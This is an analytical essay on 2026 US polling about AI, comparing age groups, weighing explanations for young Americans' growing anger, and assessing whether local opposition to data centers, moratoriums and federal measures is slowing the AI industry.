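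The 15-point gap between young and old on speed in May is too large for that, but it may be partly due to the missing "unsure" answer. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 21% of Americans aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Older people without a firm view may well have picked "too fast" because they had to pick an answer. When Pew let people say they were unsure, the age groups were almost identical.

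Older people's uncertainty also makes the young look more negative in the predictions Pew collected. With unsure respondents excluded, 52% of people under 30 and 44% of those 65 and over expected AI to have a bad effect on society, which narrows the gap from 13 points to eight. For effects on themselves, the figures become 42% and 39%, a gap of only three points. The time span also matters, because the next 20 years will cover much of a 25-year-old's career, while a 75-year-old may reasonably doubt that AI will affect her much either way.

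Pew and YouGov got opposite results on whether younger people expect AI to be good for them personally. In YouGov's June poll, 45% of respondents under 45 expected it to be good for them and 32% expected it to be bad, a more positive balance than among older people. Pew found that only 20% of those under 30 expected a good effect and 37% a bad one. The results differ partly because YouGov's group includes people aged 30 to 44, and in Pew's survey people aged 30 to 49 were the most hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives. YouGov also specified no time period and offered no answer for people who expected good and bad effects equally.

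The polls are much more consistent about change over time. Park reports that 39% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, 20 points below the share among those 65 and over. By 2026, the share of under-30s had risen to 55% and the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the same two years, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose even more, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the rise in the last year was the largest of any age group. The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

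Gallup and Pew both use probability panels and asked different questions, so their agreement is good evidence. It also supports Gallup's finding that anger rose among Gen Z. Not long ago, it was mainly older people who worried about AI. In an earlier poll, YouGov described older Americans as particularly likely to worry about AI's effects on society and the economy. Goldberg's headline would have been wrong in 2024, and by 2026 it was right about some questions and wrong about others. A headline saying that the young have soured on AI fastest would have been easier to defend.

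Pew found young people more negative than older people about AI's effect on society, even though the young use AI far more than people over 50 and frequent users think better of it than other people do. A young person must therefore typically view AI more negatively than an older person who uses it about as much.

### Americans and the rest of the world

The Stanford University figures cited in Axios's May article show global optimism about AI rising slightly between 2024 and 2025. In roughly the same period, YouGov's surveys of Americans went from an even split between positive and negative views to a clear lead for negative ones. The Stanford figures end before the spring of 2026, so they can't show whether opinion in the rest of the world has since become more negative too.

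Pew has also asked its question about concern and excitement in other countries. In 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed. Because Pew asked the same question in each country, this comparison is more reliable than one between Stanford's figures and any of the American polls.

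Two international studies from September 2026 differ in tone. Gallup found more hope than worry overall, despite much worry in the West. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes Pew's study, which found a mixture of concern and excitement in 37 countries, and pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. The studies can both be right, since people may welcome AI in general and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Much of the world shares Americans' fear about jobs, and other Western countries share their wider unease about AI.

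## What the anger is about

Fear for jobs is also a common explanation of why young Americans have become angrier about AI. But some writers think young people mostly resent what AI does to learning and creative work. Others think young people resent the companies that make AI and a government that does little to restrain those companies.

The cause of the anger affects how long it is likely to last and what could reduce it. Anger about jobs should ease once employers hire more graduates, even if AI doesn't change. Anger about learning might ease if schools changed how they use chatbots, but a hiring boom wouldn't reduce it. If young people distrust the AI companies, that distrust can outlast a recession, and better products and more jobs may not help much. The remedy would then be laws that protect people from AI's harms or give them a share of its profits.

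The Gallup survey can't show what the anger is about, because it measured anger but didn't ask respondents why they felt it. Gallup wrote only that the growing skepticism "may be related to" concerns about work and learning. The 74 presented this suggestion as a finding, reporting that respondents were angrier, "citing concerns about AI's impact on their cognitive abilities and professional opportunities". But Gallup had asked about those subjects in separate questions, without linking them to anger. Its published results contain nothing on AI companies or the government, so work and learning were the only explanations the data could have suggested.

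### Fear for jobs

Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told Axios that the anger may come from AI hurting the prospects of entry-level workers, and noted that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. He described this to The 74 as one of his "working theories", and gave the example of a student who has paid for four years of college and now sees AI disrupting her industry. That example doesn't quite fit the angriest group, because the oldest respondents were in their late twenties and most who went to college had probably left it years before.

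The age pattern has other possible explanations too. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core 🫠*, a newsletter article on the survey, notes that people aged 22 and over use AI less regularly than those aged 14 to 21. People who use AI less are angrier, which may partly explain why the oldest are the angriest. Gen Z adults are also more likely than pupils to think AI will make learning harder.

The survey's best evidence for the jobs explanation is that the share of employed Gen Zers who saw more risk than benefit in AI at work rose by 11 points in the same year that anger rose by nine. Pew Research Center has since found that fear of job losses and general concern about AI have risen together. Park reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. For each age group, the table compares the change in the share who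 expect fewer jobs with the change in the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change in points | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group's fear of job losses grew, the more its concern about AI grew, as we would expect if fear about jobs were driving the concern. But there are only four age groups, and the smaller changes could be due to chance. People who turn against AI for other reasons may also start to expect worse from it, including fewer jobs. And Americans aged 30 to 64 expect job losses about as much as young people do, but are somewhat less concerned about AI.

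Very few young people have lost a job to AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 that Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab conducted from July 29 to August 4. In it, 3% said their employer had replaced them with AI, 24% said they knew someone this had happened to, and 61% said they knew nobody. Even if everyone in that 3% had become angry as a result, they would account for at most three of the nine points by which anger rose in Gallup's survey. A small number of layoffs could produce the 24%, because one person who loses a job may have dozens of friends and relatives aged 18 to 34.

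The poll also leaves out graduates who cannot find work, a group that matters for this explanation. They have not lost a job, and they may never find out whether AI was part of the reason nobody hired them. In the same poll, 35% said finding a job would be very difficult and another 43% said it would be somewhat difficult.

Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, thought people were blaming AI for a wider discontent. His respondents were "thumbs-down on everything", including the president, the economy and both parties. He said it was "easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". He may be right, since 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year before, and 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities. In that case the anger would depend more on the economy than on anything AI companies do.

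### Whether AI is shrinking entry-level hiring

In April, Lichtenberg supported the jobs explanation in Fortune with figures on recent graduates. Their unemployment rate was 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, and 42.5% were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. Both figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which put unemployment at 5.3% one quarter earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), unemployment was still 5.7% and underemployment had fallen to 41.5%. These figures show that graduates were having a hard time, but they don't show the cause.

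Lichtenberg's evidence about the cause was a Harvard working paper, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025). He wrote that junior hiring had fallen by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI. The paper measures junior employment rather than hiring, and compares adopters with companies that have not adopted AI. It counts a company as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment in the two groups followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022, then began to diverge in early 2023. In the May 2026 version, the gap reached about 9% after six quarters, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment showed no such break.

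Adopters made up only 3.7% of the companies in the study but about 16% of the jobs. If they employ a similar share of all junior workers, a 9% drop at those companies amounts to roughly 1.4% of junior jobs overall, and less if other companies hired some of the people the adopters did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn against applying their result to the whole economy. They also find it surprising that the decline began so soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, because automation usually takes longer to affect employment. They suggest that companies may have cut back because of what they expected AI to be able to do soon. If those companies expected too much, the decline and some of the anger could be temporary.

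Other economists disagree about how much of the weakness comes from AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. It also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in those occupations had declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), entry-level advertisements fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior ones rose.

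Even that gap may have other causes. The New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) attributes 64% of the recent increase in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train newcomers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) blames low hiring in general, since hiring is low in industries with few young graduates as well as in those with many. In November, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) still described the evidence on young workers as mixed.

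Young people could be angry at AI over jobs if they believed it was responsible, even if remote work were mostly to blame. Employers encourage that belief. Lichtenberg mentions a report that nearly 60% of hiring managers use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because it sounds better than the real reasons.

Belief may also explain the timing better than the hiring figures do. By March 2025, when 22% of Gen Z said AI made them angry, junior employment at adopting companies had been falling behind for two years. Public discussion of the problem was more recent. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Wall Street Journal article from July 2025 on the falling demand for junior workers. They also quote Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, who mentioned effects on young people leaving college that September and added, "Hard to say how big it is." The article and Powell's remarks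 both came between Gallup's two surveys.

Fear about jobs explains less well why people who never use AI are far angrier than daily users. Someone who fears for her career has a strong reason to learn the technology, as many students told reporters they were doing. An aspiring illustrator might refuse to use it, but refusing is harder in most jobs.

### Learning and thinking

In the Gallup survey, 42% of respondents expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully and 38% expected it to hurt their creativity. Stewart and Tanner, in their Brookings commentary, cite a workplace survey in which 46% of Gen Z workers said AI was making them "dumber", compared with 39% of all workers. They also cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, about 20 points more than among people 65 and over.

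Some research supports these worries. Stewart and Tanner describe an MIT experiment in which people who wrote an essay with a chatbot's help struggled to quote their own work accurately. Another study found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young, although this could also be because weaker thinkers rely on AI more.

Young people have said similar things to reporters. The students Maitraye Das studied also feared for their critical thinking. Abigail Hackett, a tourism worker who took part in Gallup's survey, said she did not want "her social muscles to atrophy". *3 reasons kids hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes Wall Street Journal interviews with teenagers who refuse to use AI. They said it devalues art, makes people lazy, harms the environment and is basically fake. Lichtenberg's article opens with an imagined 16-year-old who won't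 let AI think for her.

This explanation fits the non-users well. Someone who believes chatbots weaken the mind has reason to avoid them and to be annoyed with classmates who use them and teachers who assign them. Job fears don't connect avoiding chatbots with anger as directly.

However, worries about learning don't explain the rise in anger since 2025 well. Anger rose by nine points, while Gallup found no significant change in concern about critical thinking. Views on creativity fit better, because the share who thought AI would help them come up with new ideas fell by 11 points. But losing faith in a tool's benefits seems more likely to make people indifferent than angry. If worries about learning caused the new anger, young people must have come to care more about the harm without becoming more likely to expect it. That is possible, since schools were adopting AI rules and tools quickly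 that year, but nobody has measured whether it happened.

### Power and trust

The third account is that young people are angry at the people who own and promote AI. The Verge's *In desperate times, graduates find hope in humiliating tech CEOs* (2026) describes the boos this way, under the quotation "They deserve everything they're getting."

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, made the argument a week after the first booed speech. In *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (Merchant, 2026), he disagreed with Jasmine Sun's idea that "AI populism" is a new worldview. He thought most people see AI as extending a system that was already unfair and making it more so. He thought the graduates booed because they had heard for years that AI was both erasing their careers and inevitable.

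Merchant cites an NBC News poll in which people aged 18 to 34 gave AI a favorability rating of minus 44, while people earning over $200,000 were one of the few groups to view it favorably. That fits his argument about class, but high earners also use AI more, which could partly explain why they view it more favorably. Stewart and Tanner report that 34% of workers earning $100,000 or more use it, compared with 9% of those earning under $30,000.

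Goldberg puts more of the blame on politics. She faults weak government and the industry's spending on lobbying and elections, and calls that spending "a big part of its deep unpopularity". Wealthy donors may well anger the adults who read about them, but probably few 15-year-olds follow campaign finance.

A blog post, *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, tries to separate the jobs and trust explanations by comparing the United States with China. China also has a youth unemployment problem, yet its people are much more cheerful about AI, which the post attributes to decades of rising living standards that taught them to trust their leaders. The comparison suggests that weak job markets don't turn people against AI everywhere. But it is poor evidence for the trust explanation, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize official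 policy.

Stewart and Tanner trace the distrust back furthest, describing a decade of falling confidence in technology companies. They cite a 2023 Brookings analysis, which found that the youngest Americans had lost confidence fastest. The analysis warned that early goodwill toward new technologies such as chatbots would probably be short-lived. Many of the companies selling AI also built social media, and 64% of Americans told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. Brookings receives donations from Microsoft, which sells AI, but Stewart and Tanner's conclusions are unfavorable to the industry. They recommend legal protections for workers, creative work and the environment.

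A ten-year decline can't by itself explain a one-year jump. Hrynowski's second theory, that learning about the harms of social media had made Gen Z wary of AI, has the same problem. The 74 mentions the surgeon general's call for a warning about social media, but that came before both surveys. It also mentions two jury verdicts against social media companies, but those came in March 2026, when Gallup's interviews were ending or already over.

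Trust also seems to have fallen quickly. In Gallup's separate survey with Bentley University, the share of young adults who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose 12 points between 2025 and 2026. That is about as large as the rise in anger, though the drop in trust may be a result of the anger rather than its cause.

Distrust of AI companies could explain why non-users are the angriest, if they avoid chatbots to boycott those companies. But people can resent the companies and still use their chatbots, and nobody has published figures on how many non-users are boycotting.

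### What a survey would have to ask

The jobs and trust explanations partly address different questions, since a graduate can easily be angry about losing a career and also angry at the company she blames for it. Sami Wargo, who booed the AI promoter at Marquette, called AI "an increasing threat towards our jobs" but also criticized her university, telling Fortune that inviting him was "a little bit tone deaf".

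A pollster would therefore need to ask angry respondents what about AI makes them angry and whom they hold responsible. It would be best to let them answer the first question in their own words, because a list of reasons suggests answers. Gallup's 2026 sample included about 490 angry people. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error on their answers would be about 6.5 points, small enough to distinguish a reason given by half of them from one given by a quarter. For the roughly 175 angry people who never use AI, the margin would be about 11 points. The pollster should also ask this group why they don't use AI and whether they were angry before they decided not to.

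People don't always know why they feel as they do, so an experiment would help. A pollster could describe the same AI tool to everyone but tell some respondents, chosen at random, that no jobs will be lost, others that it improves students' reasoning, and others that a public body owns it. The description that reduced anger most would point to the most important cause. Gallup could also survey the same panel members again a year later and check whether those who had since found work were less angry.

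## Whether public hostility can slow the AI industry

The strongest claim in the May coverage was that public hostility had already begun to slow the AI industry. Axios supported this with the notes from Morgan Stanley, which called public pushback "a binding constraint", and Jefferies, which wrote that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors.

The claim that public hostility can slow the AI industry depends on a chain of events: residents stop data centers, AI companies end up with less computing power, and investors become less willing to pay for further expansion.

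Any of these links could fail. A developer that loses in one county may build in the next, and computing power may be limited by something other than permission to build. Economists call a constraint binding if loosening it would increase output. A company with permits for ten data centers but chips for only six loses nothing, for now, if a town refuses to permit an eleventh. Morgan Stanley's phrase therefore implies not just that protests are a nuisance, but that AI companies would be building more today if they faced less local opposition.

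### Counting canceled and delayed projects

Three organizations publish regular counts, and they count different things. Heatmap Pro counts data center cancellations that follow local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* gives Heatmap Pro's figures as two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, a record for a single quarter.

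Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts blocked and delayed projects together. Its report *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. That is more projects than in all of 2025, though their total value is slightly lower. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

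The third count comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Johnson (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

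| Counted by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2024 | cancellations after local opposition | 6 | – |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | cancellations after local opposition | 25 | – |
| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | cancellations after local opposition | more than 20 | – |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | blocked or delayed | at least 48 | $156 billion |
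| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | stopped by community opposition | 7 | – |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Adding these counts together could count the same project more than once. A project that its developer abandoned in February after protests would be among Heatmap Pro's cancellations and probably also among Data Center Watch's 75 projects. If all of Heatmap Pro's first-quarter cancellations are among the 75, roughly 50 projects remain, and many of those may only be delayed. Adding one tracker's quarterly counts together could also count a project twice, since one that was waiting for approval in March may still have been waiting in June.

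The Spectator, using another definition, reported more than 70 rejections or restrictions in the first four months of 2026. That count excludes projects that developers withdrew, which made up almost a third of Relae's total, but includes restrictions, which do not necessarily stop any particular project.

The third-quarter doubling reported in headlines is relative to the same quarter of 2025. Local opposition stopped far more projects in 2026 than in 2025, but the quarterly figures don't show that it kept growing after the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's total fell by 40% between the first and second quarters. The number of opposition groups it had found more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833, but rose only to 843 in the second. Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, fewer than Heatmap Pro counted in the first, though the two may define a cancellation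 differently.

Deciding why a project failed is also partly a matter of judgment. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, that the developer Natelli Investments abandoned. The company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings. Both explanations could be true, and the protests may have contributed to the delay, but anyone relying on the developer's statement would attribute the failure to zoning, while a campaigner would attribute it to the protests.

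Cancellations should also rise simply because developers are proposing more data centers. Heatmap Pro's researchers answered that cancellations had quadrupled in a year when data centers' electricity use grew by about 22%. That answer is weak because current electricity use depends mostly on buildings that developers proposed years ago. The number of proposals would be a better comparison. Heatmap Pro listed 770 planned projects around the end of 2025, so the year's 25 cancellations equaled about 3% of them. Local people were contesting at least 99. Heatmap Pro's review suggested that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are eventually canceled. At that rate, about 40 of the 99 contested projects would be canceled, or 5% of those planned.

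Those shares predate the surge of early 2026 and may be too low even for 2025. Heatmap News, the publication behind the service, called its early data on contested projects preliminary and "likely an undercount".

### What the industry loses

Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) found that most cancellations come while developers are still buying land or seeking zoning and planning approval. In the cases it examined from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. When a project is canceled this early, the developer loses the cost of the application and some months of work, but can spend the construction money elsewhere.

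Many of these plans would have failed anyway. Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of current projects to be completed. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. If one in ten would otherwise have been built, the industry lost about half a gigawatt. That estimate is probably too low, because a developer who fights residents for months may be more serious than average, but 4.7 gigawatts is almost certainly too high.

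The dollar figures have a similar weakness because they give the announced value of whole projects, and a large campus can take years to build. Lichtenberg put blocked projects at between 8% and 20% of one year of the largest companies' capital spending, and called that "significant, but not structural". The 20% figure matches the $156 billion for 2025 divided by the roughly $785 billion the companies were expected to spend in 2026. But that calculation compares several years of planned construction with one year of spending, and it counts delayed projects as lost.

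A delayed data center can still open. Lichtenberg reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began a few weeks later anyway. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have started suing over blocked projects, with some early success. A project blocked in the first quarter may therefore be under construction by the end of the year, which the trackers' quarterly totals would not show.

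Delays still cost money. The three largest cloud companies have signed $379 billion of leases that have yet to begin, and Lichtenberg notes that these contracts were signed on the assumption that particular sites would open on schedule. Only 1.4% of space in the main data center markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). A company whose new site opens a year late therefore can't easily rent space elsewhere, and it loses a year of sales to customers who were ready to buy.

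Lichtenberg thought the large companies regarded a blocked permit as "a routing problem, not a stop sign". That has been a reasonable view while most of the country was open to them. In Texas, for example, local opposition caused no cancellations in 2025. But rerouting gets harder as more places refuse, and towns have begun to react to projects proposed nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

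### What the companies are spending

The largest companies have raised their construction budgets, when we might expect them to make cuts if opposition were seriously restricting the industry. On May 11, six days before Axios published "An AI hate wave is here", the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, to $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. Four large technology companies raised their spending plans again over the summer, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*.

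By October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Their combined total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports they spent in 2025. Axios itself that month published Davis and Olson (2026), *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, under the headline "Local pushback mounts, but AI buildout surges on".

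Rising spending doesn't prove that opposition has had no effect, because the companies might have spent more without it. Budgets in dollars also overstate the growth in computing power when equipment gets more expensive, and Moody's expected prices for the main kinds of memory chip to rise by more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026. The budgets cover the whole world, while the trackers' figures in the table are for the United States.

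Still, these budgets make it unlikely that the industry is already slowing down. CBRE also found record construction in the first half of the year. At most, the evidence suggests that the industry is growing a little more slowly, or at a higher cost, than it would if everyone welcomed data centers.

The evidence for the claim about investors is weaker. Jefferies may have accurately described what its clients were saying, but large technology companies with good credit ratings had borrowed around $240 billion since September 2025 to pay for construction, so plenty of lenders were still willing. Investors also have reasons to worry that don't involve public hostility. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, from October, reports that the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than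 their businesses brought in.

### Power, chips and permission

Many data centers are late for reasons unrelated to public opinion. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centers due to open in 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) puts the total due that year at 140 projects with a demand of 16 gigawatts, and lists shortages of power and grid equipment alongside community opposition as causes of delay. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction. A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a site where construction had not begun by February was unlikely to open by December, even without local opposition.

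Headlines reported the upper end of Sightline's range on its own, and *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) still used a figure of that size in July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction site by site, disputed the claim that half of the year's American data centers would be late. It agreed that delays and cancellations were happening, and had predicted several of them, but it found other sites on schedule. Its forecast for the cloud company CoreWeave matched the company's own target of 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026.

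Moody's considered chip shortages a more pressing constraint than local opposition. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* reports that data centers were on course to use nearly half of the world's memory supply, and that analysts expect the shortage to last through 2027. While chips remain this scarce, a company that loses one site can send its chips to another. Opposition would constrain the industry more once the chip shortage ended, if sites were then scarce.

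Local permission seems to have become more important. CBRE now lists local approvals, along with power and fiber connections, among the limits on where developers can build. The Information reported that some industry executives worried more about community resistance than about the supply of power. Their view deserves some weight because they would lose money if they misjudged the problem, although some may blame residents to avoid questions about their own planning.

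These causes also overlap. If a utility has no power to spare, residents have more reason to fear higher bills and are more likely to fight the project. If the county then refuses it, a tracker will list the project as lost to opposition, though the county might have refused it even if its residents liked AI.

### Who opposes data centers, and why

In a Gallup survey published in May, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition seems to have grown quickly. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* describes a Heatmap Pro poll in which a majority said they would "strongly" oppose a data center near their home. Nine months earlier, the public had been about evenly divided.

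Young people's anger at AI probably isn't behind the cancellations, because people under 30 were the age group least opposed to data centers in YouGov's poll of May 29 to June 1.

| Would they support a data center in their community? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32% | 50% |
| 30 and over | 22% | 62% |
| Democrats | 22% | 64% |
| Independents | 18% | 63% |
| Republicans | 34% | 52% |
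| All adults | 24% | 60% |

Heatmap Pro's June poll found the opposite. Rogelberg reports that the growth of AI infrastructure was most unpopular among Democrats and young people. The two polls may differ because of what they asked. YouGov's definition of a data center, a large facility that houses computer servers, did not mention AI, and a question about AI infrastructure might bring out more of young people's dislike of AI. The results could also differ because ordinary polls include few people under 30.

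The Gallup Gen Z survey has no results on data centers, so it is weak evidence that public hostility can slow their construction. In YouGov's poll, most people over 30 opposed a local data center, and they greatly outnumber people under 30, so the opposition would remain large even if every young opponent switched sides. A town council that refuses a project is probably responding more to homeowners than to students.

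It isn't clear how much of this opposition is about AI. Heatmap Pro found that water use was the most common objection, mentioned in more than 40% of contested projects, followed by energy consumption and higher electricity prices. Uptime Intelligence says campaigners rarely distinguish between types of data center, so smaller facilities for ordinary business computing often face the same resistance as the giant ones that train AI models. It also cites a Politico poll which found that an extra $10 a month on energy bills would halve voters' support for a local data center. People have grounds to worry about prices, since Rogelberg mentions studies that expect data centers to raise wholesale electricity costs by between 6% and 29% by the end of the decade.

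Platformer, a technology newsletter, thinks fear of losing jobs to AI is a main reason for the opposition, though it cites no survey of opponents. But the comparison with nuclear power suggests that people are objecting to more than living near industry. They have long had serious fears about nuclear plants, yet 18 percentage points more of them object to data centers. The Spectator's writer, who has also documented hundreds of rejections of wind and solar projects, found the anger at data centers different and more widely shared, and attributed it partly to distrust of Big Tech and its richest owners.

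People's reason for opposing data centers matters because companies can reduce or cover higher water and electricity bills. In January, President Trump wrote that he never wanted Americans to pay higher bills because of data centers, and a day later Microsoft announced its "Community-First AI Infrastructure" plan to limit the local impact of its sites. Other companies have offered to cover rate increases. If residents accept such offers, opposition will make AI more expensive to provide without much reducing the amount of computing power, but people who object to AI itself have no reason to accept.

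Where projects failed in 2025 also suggests local grievances more than a national mood. Most of the cancellations were in Republican states such as Kentucky and Indiana, in counties that had voted for Trump, even though YouGov's poll later found Republicans less opposed to data centers than Democrats. Developers had been moving from established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas where residents had little experience of such large projects, according to Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher.

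### Local and state bans

Opponents can affect many projects at once by changing the rules. Davis and Olson found that local and state governments passed 173 new moratoriums, or temporary bans, on data centers in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. The bans usually give officials time to write rules on issues such as noise, water and power. Most of those described in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* last six to 18 months.

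Some governments now act before anyone has proposed a project. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium in August because developers had approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Such a ban cancels no existing project, so the total of 173 moratoriums isn't a count of lost data centers. But moratoriums reduce the number of places where a developer can go after losing elsewhere, which makes them a bigger long-term threat to the industry than most single cancellations.

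State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Few of these proposals have succeeded. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April that would have paused permits for facilities drawing 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a popular project in the town of Jay. She did sign a law that bars data centers from state tax incentives.

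New York went further, with a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause on grid connections. The Texas order could affect the industry more than dozens of town moratoriums, because the state had been one of the easiest places to build. It is hard to tell how much public opinion contributed, since the order could be a response to angry voters, a shortage of power, or both.

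### The November elections

Seventeen ballot measures on data centers advanced during the 2026 election cycle, on subjects including zoning, noise, energy and whether voters must approve new projects. McLaren, writing for the planning news site Planetizen, described the midterms as "ruled by data center ballot measures". Data centers had a less obvious effect on who won office. According to Planetizen's summary of reporting by The Daily Yonder, Texas, Ohio and Georgia all changed party control, but local data centers had a mixed effect on how people voted in rural counties.

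Data Center Watch had similarly found in September that there was limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. There are individual cases, including the council members who lost their seats in Festus, Missouri, and a Democrat who campaigned on the burden of data centers and won a reliably Republican seat in Virginia's legislature in November 2025. But a state or national race involves many other issues, and a candidate who opposes data centers may win because of one of those, such as grocery prices.

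Politicians can change their position on data centers before anyone has shown that the issue wins votes. According to Data Center Watch, candidates in both parties increasingly treat data centers as an election issue. Legislators may block a project just because they believe voters will punish them if they don't. In August, Axios described this competition for votes as part of the industry's nightmare, though so far it has produced far more bills than laws.

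### Federal measures

The federal government has mostly taken the industry's side on construction. In September, Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). After the midterms, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centers, and Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, demanded "an immediate change to the status quo". To become law, a moratorium would need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

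The most abrupt federal restriction of 2026 came from a security concern. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, to foreign nationals, after Amazon reported a possible way around Fable's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic shut the models down for all users. The department lifted the ban a few weeks later, when the company agreed to look for and address security risks. Platformer traces the administration's new interest in regulation to its discovery of what Mythos could do in cyberattacks. The ban took two leading products off the market, which no town council could do, and public hostility appears to have played no part in it.

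The proposals before Congress also deal mainly with dangerous models. As of December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members had put forward three major plans to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, which would slow the industry more directly than any data center ban. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

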